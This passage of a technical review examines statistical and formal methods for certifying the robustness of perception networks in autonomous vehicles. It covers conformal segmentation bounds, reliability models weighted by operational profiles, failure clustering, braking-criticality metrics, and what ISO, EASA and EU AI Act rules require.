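4. Mark a pixel as robust if the lowest score of its original label is above the highest score of every other label. If the ranges overlap, mark it as unknown.

Only one of the 8,000 pictures then lies outside the ranges. If at least 0.1% of all draws lay outside them, the chance of finding at most one in a sample of 8,000 would be only 0.3%. So, with 99.7% confidence, all the pixels marked as robust keep their labels at the same time in at least 99.9% of draws. This is the same binomial calculation as for a single label.

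The main version replaces the box of ranges with a tighter shape built from 4,000 earlier outputs, plus a margin for error. It took 18.3 minutes on average for a street-scene network with 12.5 million parameters. The simple version took 3.5 minutes for a network with 65.9 million parameters, but it used only 921 draws and its guarantee covered 99% of draws. The deterministic verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on the 12.5-million-parameter network and two medical ones.

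For one street picture, Hashemi and colleagues sampled a million more perturbations. About three fell outside the calculated set, although the guarantee allowed 1,000. The calculated score ranges were almost twice as wide as the observed ones, so the method may mark some pixels as unknown even though their labels never change. An assessor who cares only about labels could skip the scores, use the first batch to select pixels whose labels never changed, and then count the new pictures in which any of those labels change.

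These tests perturb images by darkening randomly chosen bright pixels or by adding noise, and neither resembles a moving camera or a dark street. The noise also makes the comparison with randomized smoothing misleading. On Cityscapes, a collection of street pictures, two smoothing methods left between 5% and 39% of pixels without a certificate, while the conformal method left less than 0.08%.

But the smoothing certificates cover every perturbation up to a given length, while the conformal result concerns random perturbations up to that length. Even at the largest length tested, 0.82 on a scale where full brightness is 1, random noise spread over 6.3 million pixel values changes each value by about 0.08 of a level out of 255, which rounding to whole levels would erase. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ and that theirs assumes a uniform distribution. They suggest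 that future work replace it with the worst of several distributions.

Fast worst-case certificates for segmentation exist for specially built networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) constrains the layers so that the scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the perturbation's length. This limits how much an attacker can change the scores of all pixels combined with a perturbation of a given length.

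Suppose changing four pixels takes perturbations of at least 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A perturbation of length 0.5 can change several of them together only if the squares of their minimum sizes add up to no more than 0.25. The three smallest squares total 0.14, and adding the fourth gives 0.30, so at most three pixels can change. Sorting all the pixels in this way is so quick that the whole certificate takes under 0.1 seconds for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Massena and colleagues put this at about 600 times faster than smoothing.

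The certificate needs no distribution, but it measures change by the length of an additive perturbation. Brightening a colour picture of that size by one level out of 255 is already a perturbation of length about 7, so a certificate for lengths below 1 does not cover the change in lighting at dusk.

### Errors that depend on where the vehicle is

A wrong answer on one picture may or may not lead to an accident. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, combine sampling and proof to follow an error through to the vehicle's movement:

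1. Record many drives and measure the error of the network's position estimate at each step.
2. Divide the possible positions into regions and find a limit on the error in each. For a target of 95% of drives, the regions share the remaining 5%.
3. Starting from all permitted starting positions, calculate every position the vehicle can reach if its errors stay within these limits.

The third step uses equations for the vehicle and its controller, so it is a proof. Only the limits on the error come from samples. Setting a separate limit for each region helps because cameras work better in some places than in others, and a single limit would have to be wide enough for the worst place.

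The image test uses Mountain Car, a simulated car that must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred grey pictures of 400 by 600 pixels. Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 drives of 90 steps, using half to choose the regions and limits and half for testing. With seven regions, the sets of reachable positions were 21% smaller in total than in the best time-based version, where the limits depend on time instead of position. The limits held for 95.2% of test drives, compared with 94.2% for the time-based version, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With two or three regions, the sets were larger than in the best time-based version.

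The second test uses a model racing car that steers by laser measurements, so it provides no evidence about cameras. The improvement was small. The proof showed that the car stays at least 21 cm from the walls, compared with 20 cm for the best time-based version.

Geng and colleagues describe the blur as a test under distribution shift, and it is a shift for the network, whose training pictures varied in contrast but weren't blurred. The error limits, however, come from drives with the same blur as the test drives, so the experiment doesn't show that the limits would hold in new conditions. For example, limits based on drives in dry weather may not hold in rain. Recordings from a real vehicle would have the advantage of including effects that nobody has written a formula for, such as moving shadows or dirt on the lens, as often as they occurred during those drives.

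### A stop sign in fog, rain and glare

A simulator can produce such conditions on demand. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. Five ready-made object detectors examined the camera images. The test counts as safe if the detectors' average confidence in the sign reaches 0.75 before the car comes within 25.55 m of it, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and then stays at or above that level.

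The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four arrangements of other vehicles near the sign, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes. A second set of 1,056 scenes went up to the simulator's most extreme weather and added obstacles such as trees, as well as altered signs. These are some of the scenes described in the paper:

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reaches 0.75 |
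|---|---|---|
| Clear, nothing near the sign | above 0.75 | well before 25.55 m |
| Clear, ambulance partly hides the sign | about 0 | under 13.55 m |
| Heavy rain at night, same ambulance | about 0 | about 12.55 m |
| Heavy rain by day, same ambulance | about 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Rain, fog and cloud at night, same ambulance | about 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Heaviest rain, thick fog, low sun, tree | about 0.70 | 19.55 m, but steadily only from about 8 m |

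The ambulance causes most of the delay in these examples. When it is present, rain, fog and darkness delay recognition by only another metre or two. The evidence about weather itself comes from comparisons across the whole set, in which the confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, fell as fog thickened in all four arrangements, including the one with a clear view of the sign. Its results varied most when thick fog was combined with darkness.

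The example with glare is hard to interpret because the sign also had altered colours and texture. In clear weather without glare, the average confidence in an altered sign was only about 0.40 at the stopping distance, so the alterations alone could explain a failure.

Rain also lengthens the stopping distance. By the paper's formula, a car with a reaction time of one second needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 50.7 m on wet asphalt, but Vassilev and colleagues use the dry distance for every scene. A detector that recognises the sign at 30 m in heavy rain therefore passes, although the car could not stop in time.

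The share of scenes that pass isn't a success probability, because the scenes aren't weighted by how often their conditions occur on real roads. In the first set, a third take place at night, two thirds have fog, and three quarters have a vehicle in front of or behind the sign. An assessor could add such weights, but they would be coarse with only three levels of fog. The average confidence isn't the probability of being right either. If four detectors are 90% confident and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 72% and the scene fails. In drives with a real car, recognition was also worse in poor conditions, but there were too few drives to check the simulator's figures.

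### When a low failure probability and a refusal are both right

Suppose all angles in a 60° range are equally likely and a network fails only in a band 0.01° wide. Its failure probability is 0.01/60, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. A sample of 5,000 random angles misses the band with probability

(1 − 1.7 × 10⁻⁴)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 43%.

If it does, the exact binomial bound at δ = 10⁻⁴ correctly puts the failure probability below 0.18%. A verifier can't certify the same range because the network fails somewhere in it, but the two results don't contradict each other.

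Random sampling needs about 27,600 draws for a 99% chance of hitting the band, whereas a grid with steps of 0.01° is certain to hit it with 6,001 points.

The verifier can also narrow down where the band lies. If it proves that 59 of the 60 one-degree intervals contain no failures, the failure probability is at most 1.7%, a weaker limit than the one from sampling. Splitting the remaining interval into 100 pieces leaves at most two unproven, which lowers the limit to 0.033% and shows where to look for the failure.

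The samples may also show signs of a narrow band of failures that they miss. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a rotation of 0.01° moves even the corners by only 0.004 pixels and changes a pixel value by about one level at most. If a network fails in a band that narrow, the right label therefore probably has only a small lead at the angles around it. With 5,000 draws, neighbouring samples are 0.012° apart on average, so some of them are likely to land close to the band. An assessor who records the smallest lead as well as the number of errors can then look more closely at that angle, even if no sample fell in the band.

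### The approaches side by side

The network sizes in this table are the ones tested, not fixed limits. "Shadows" stands for any effect that the chosen formula leaves out.

| Approach | Access to the network | Size of network | Parameters varied together | Shadows | Meaning of a negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, as in PRoA | outputs only | ImageNet classifiers | any number | only if the sampled pictures contain them | too many draws fail the test, or the sample is too small to decide |
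| Line bounds for rotation and scaling, as in Super-DeepG | all weights | a ResNet for TinyImageNet | one or two | not covered | no proof, though the network may be robust |
| Line bounds for homographies | all weights | competition networks and a runway classifier | one | shadows on the flat surface move with it, but a change in the sun's position is not covered | no proof; a failure found may be one that no camera can record |
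| Smoothing over camera positions or pixel noise | outputs only, but the vehicle must use the vote | any, at the cost of many runs per picture | few for camera motion | only those in the model of the scene | the vote is too close to certify |
| Conformal bounds for segmentation | scores | up to 65.9 million parameters | over 100,000 noise values | only if the sampled pictures contain them | the score ranges of a pixel overlap |
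| Segmentation networks with limited sensitivity | built in before training | a large street-scene network | every pixel value | not covered beyond very small changes | the guaranteed accuracy is too low, though the true one may be higher |
| Conformal bounds with a proof about movement | recorded errors, plus equations for the vehicle and controller | a small image network | whatever varied in the recordings | covered as often as they occur in the recordings | the vehicle might reach an unsafe position, or the error limits are too wide |
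| Grid of simulated scenes | outputs only | five ready-made detectors | five weather settings and the obstacles | drawn by the simulator, with its own errors | the detectors fail in that simulated scene |

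## How does a failure probability per image become a claim about a system?

A failure probability p(x) describes one picture, but a car or an aircraft takes millions. To make a claim about the vehicle, an assessor has to average p(x) over the pictures the vehicle will take, convert the result into errors per hour, and work out which errors are dangerous. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the network alone, and regards how to get rigorously from results about the network to claims about the system as an open research question.

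### From one picture to a population

An assessor first needs λ, the probability that the network misclassifies the next picture it receives in use. It is the average of p(x) over all pictures, weighted by how often each kind occurs. The most direct way to estimate λ is to draw labelled pictures at random from real use, perturb them and count the errors.

The number of different pictures then matters more than the number of perturbations of each. Suppose a network fails on 40% of the perturbations of one picture in ten and never fails on the others, so λ is 4%. With 100 pictures and 100 perturbations of each, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the choice of pictures. Using 10,000 pictures and one perturbation of each requires the same number of network runs but reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points.

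Labelled pictures from real use are often scarce, or come in the wrong proportions because the developer collected equal numbers of each kind. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed a reliability model for this situation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended it to robots. It has four steps:

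1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell has the same true label.
2. Estimate Opᵢ, the share of inputs in use that fall into cell i. Together these shares form the operational profile.
3. Estimate λᵢ, the failure probability within the cell, by sampling or splitting. A proof that covers part of the cell can also give an upper limit on it.
4. Add up the products Opᵢ · λᵢ to get λ, and combine the uncertainties.

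If the errors of all these estimates are independent, the variance of λ is the sum over all cells of

λᵢ² · V(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ² · V(λᵢ) + V(Opᵢ) · V(λᵢ),

where V is the variance of an estimate. Adding 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate of λ gives an approximate upper limit with 97.5% confidence.

### An example with three parts

For changes in lighting, each cell can be a lighting condition instead of a tiny region of pixel values. Suppose an engineer takes one light reading on each of 400 independent drives to estimate each condition's share, then tests the network on 10,000 independent pictures from each condition. The table gives the estimates and their standard deviations.

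| Condition | Share of pictures | Failure probability | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% ± 2.0 | 0.10% ± 0.03 | 0.08% |
| Dusk | 15% ± 1.8 | 1.0% ± 0.10 | 0.15% |
| Night | 5% ± 1.1 | 8.0% ± 0.27 | 0.40% |

The total is λ = 0.63%, with a standard deviation of 0.095 points and an upper limit of about 0.82%. About 85% of the variance comes from the share of night pictures. Recording more drives would therefore lower the limit, but testing the network on a million more pictures would barely change it. The limit is slightly too high because the formula treats the three shares as independent, although they have to add up to 100%.

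Night pictures are 5% of the total but account for nearly two thirds of the failures, so a developer would start with them. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn that a search for failures that ignores the operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs in use) can waste tests on inputs that almost never occur.

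### How far to trust the model's results

Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried the model on three artificial data sets in which each input is two numbers. The estimates of λ were 0.49%, 0.83% and 0.52%, but the networks' test errors were 1.80%, 8.00% and 0.79%. If the test data follow the operational profile, as the model assumes for its data, the test error is a fair estimate of λ, so it is hard to accept the model's estimate for the second data set, which is about ten times lower.

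The likely cause is that the model labels cells that contain no data by a vote among the network's own answers, so a cell in which the network is consistently wrong counts as perfect. The gap is widest for the data set with the sparsest data, which fits this explanation. The published upper limits also look too low. For the first data set, Dong and colleagues list a variance of 0.000004, which would put the limit at 0.88%, but they report 0.4899%. Either they left out the square root or the variance column contains standard deviations.

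The space of possible pictures has far too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and use these to estimate how common it is. They then test a random selection of regions around pictures and weight each region by its estimated frequency. But if the pictures already come from the operational profile, common ones are also selected more often, so the method counts their frequency twice. For example, if one region contains 90% of the pictures and has a failure probability of 1%, and another of equal size contains 10% and has a failure probability of 20%, the correct average is 2.9%, but weighting twice gives 1.2%.

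With the earlier version, Zhao and colleagues estimated λ at 23.4% for a CIFAR-10 network whose test error was 8.5%. Unlike the test error, their estimate includes failures caused by adding noise to each picture. It may also include errors caused by the compression, which blurs pictures.

### A guarantee over all confident predictions

An assessor may instead want to know how many pictures are robust. Not all of them can be, because every useful classifier has inputs right next to a decision boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) deals with this by letting the network abstain near the boundary.

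Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, restrict the claim to confident predictions and allow a few exceptions. They draw pictures at random and record two numbers for each, the softmax score of the predicted label and the distance to the nearest change of label. Suppose no sampled picture has a score of at least κ and a distance below ρ. Then, with confidence 1 − δ,

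P(distance < ρ, given a score of at least κ) < ε / p_min,

where ε is an error rate chosen in advance and p_min is a share of pictures that must be able to reach the score κ. The statement holds for all such values of κ and ρ at once, so the assessor may choose them after seeing the results.

The number of pictures needed depends only on ε, δ and the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the tested regions can be. The VC dimension is 2 here because the method reduces each picture to two numbers. Picture size, network size and the number of labels affect how long each distance takes to compute, but not how many pictures are needed. At δ = 1%, the method needs 31,635 pictures for ε = 0.25% and 989,534 for ε = 0.01%. For a single pair of κ and ρ fixed beforehand, the exact binomial rule would need only about 50,000 pictures for ε = 0.01% at the same δ.

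The method works with any sound local check, so the distance could be the smallest turn or change in brightness that alters the label. Blohm and colleagues used an attack for their CIFAR-10 networks, but an attack can miss the nearest failure and make a picture look more robust than it is. The guarantee also counts a picture as robust if the network's label for it is stable but wrong.

The limit is very sensitive to the choice of pictures. If the sampled distribution and the real one can differ by up to Λ in the probability of any event, the limit rises to (ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ). With ε = 0.01% and p_min = 1%, the limit is 1% when Λ is zero and 12% when Λ is 0.1%. When Λ is 0.5%, the limit exceeds 100% and gives no information. In the experiments, the samples were noisy copies of a much smaller number of pictures. Even so, the results on separate test pictures were consistent with the guarantee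 in 211 of 230 runs.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) stays closer to the failure probability. It samples images from a generator and estimates p(x) by multilevel splitting for only some of them. It then uses these estimates to fit a linear model that predicts p(x) from how far the correct label leads under random perturbations, and combines the predictions for all the images into one cumulative curve.

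### From frames to hours

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If the failure probability per frame is 10⁻⁴, the network fails on an average of 10.8 frames an hour. If the probability is 5%, the tolerance in PRoA, the average is 5,400.

These averages are correct whether or not the frames are independent, but they leave open how the failures are spread over time. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene in the same light, so a network that fails on one will often fail on the next. All three cases below have the same failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per frame:

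| Length of each run of failures | Failures per hour | Average time between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 10.8 | 5.6 minutes |
| 30 frames (1 second) | 10.8 | 2.8 hours |
| 300 frames (10 seconds) | 10.8 | 28 hours |

If the frames were independent, the chance that any given frame starts a run of 30 failures would be 10⁻¹²⁰. The reliability model assumes that successive inputs are independent, so an assessor can't use it to predict how often the longer runs occur.

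Clustering also weakens the evidence from test drives. The 180 draws without a failure justify approval at a 5% tolerance only if they are independent, but 180 consecutive frames at 30 frames per second cover just six seconds of one scene.

Averaging over conditions hides just as much. In the three-part example, λ = 0.63% corresponds to 680 failures an hour, but the network would produce about 108 an hour by day and 8,640 at night. The average is therefore far too low for a delivery van that works only at night.

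### Which failures matter

Whether a run of failures is dangerous depends on how much room the car has to brake. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by the braking it would demand. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v with reaction time t needs a deceleration of

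v² / 2(R − vt).

A car travelling at 20 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 3.7 m/s² to avoid hitting a stopped car 60 m ahead. If the network misses the stopped car for one frame, the required deceleration stays below 3.8 m/s². After a full second of missed frames it is 5.9 m/s², and after two seconds, or 60 frames, it is 14.3 m/s², which is beyond the limit of 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues assume for emergency braking. Missing 60 frames in a row therefore causes a crash, but missing 60 frames scattered over a longer approach may have no effect.

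Simulations of one car following another support this. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the car ahead more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect on collisions.

Many errors do no harm. Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on recorded drives, two using only lidar (laser distance measurement) and one combining lidar with cameras. Depending on the system and the type of error, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they set for critical errors. The combined system once missed a vehicle straight ahead for about 16 seconds, but both vehicles were slowing down, and the braking required peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s². Even among missed cars rated critical, about 90% on one data set were not in the vehicle's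 path. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding failures worth examining, not for certifying safety.

Tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes how a tracker estimates the position of a missed object from detections in earlier frames. A tracker therefore offers little protection when a car first comes into view against a low sun, because there are no earlier detections to use.

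A second sensor helps most when it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail on 1% of frames in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of driving, and never fail otherwise. Each has an average failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Even if their failures during the rain are independent, both fail together on one frame in a million, not the one in 100 million obtained by multiplying the averages. Monitoring software that is less complex than the main system can detect only some of that system's errors, according to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021).

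### From errors to crashes

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) combines these factors in one calculation. For each type of dangerous situation, it multiplies how often the situation occurs by the probability that it involves a harmful sequence of errors and the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash. It then adds up the results, plus an allowance for situations that nobody thought of.

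Suppose a car turns left across oncoming traffic twice an hour. In dry weather it fails to detect an approaching car for dangerously long in one turn out of 10,000, and in rain in one out of 500. If it rains 10% of the time, this error occurs in an average of 2.9 turns out of 10,000. If the other driver usually brakes, so that only one error in ten ends in a crash, the result is about one crash in 17,000 hours of driving.

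The probability of a whole sequence of errors is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a dangerous sequence is five misses in a row and the network misses 10% of frames. The probability of that sequence is 10⁻⁵ if the misses are independent, but 10% if they occur because one car in ten has a surface that the sensor can't pick up. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain as independent and those caused by a car's surface as dependent. Treating rain errors as independent seems optimistic, because spray or a wet lens lasts much longer than a frame.

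Dong and colleagues work in the opposite direction for an underwater robot. They start with an accident, such as the robot coming too close to a pipeline, and use a fault tree to trace it back to possible causes, one of which is a misclassified object. The largest acceptable accident rate then determines how reliable the classifier must be. They suggest basing that rate on how well human divers and remote operators do the same job, but the data are lacking. Their argument covers only classification, not tracking, the position of objects or the timing of detections.

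All these calculations depend on assumptions about the sensor and its surroundings. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems such as robots and vehicles. They found that the assumptions about sensing and perception were often too vague to test.

### What standards and regulators ask for

None of the main standards and regulations sets a maximum acceptable failure probability per image, so the developer has to derive one from the risk of the whole system.

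ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, covers both sampling and proof. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even when nothing is broken, for example when a camera system fails to detect a pedestrian at dusk. The manufacturer sets criteria for the acceptable remaining risk and must show that the vehicle meets them in both known and unforeseen situations. Much of the evidence is statistical, such as long test drives without dangerous behaviour, and formal proof is not required. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI in vehicles, including a structured argument that the AI component meets its safety requirements. A developer can support that argument with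 statistics, proofs or both.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The agency asks applicants for numerical bounds on how well performance carries over from test data to new data, and for evidence that the trained model is stable under small changes and robust in adverse conditions. It accepts statistical evidence and treats formal methods as a possible way to show stability and robustness. The guidance isn't binding, and in November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications.

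Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It leaves room for both statistical tests and proofs, since it prescribes neither. The article doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft approved under EU vehicle and aviation laws, but the European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components under those laws. For other products, the Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The consolidated text of the Act gives the dates in force.
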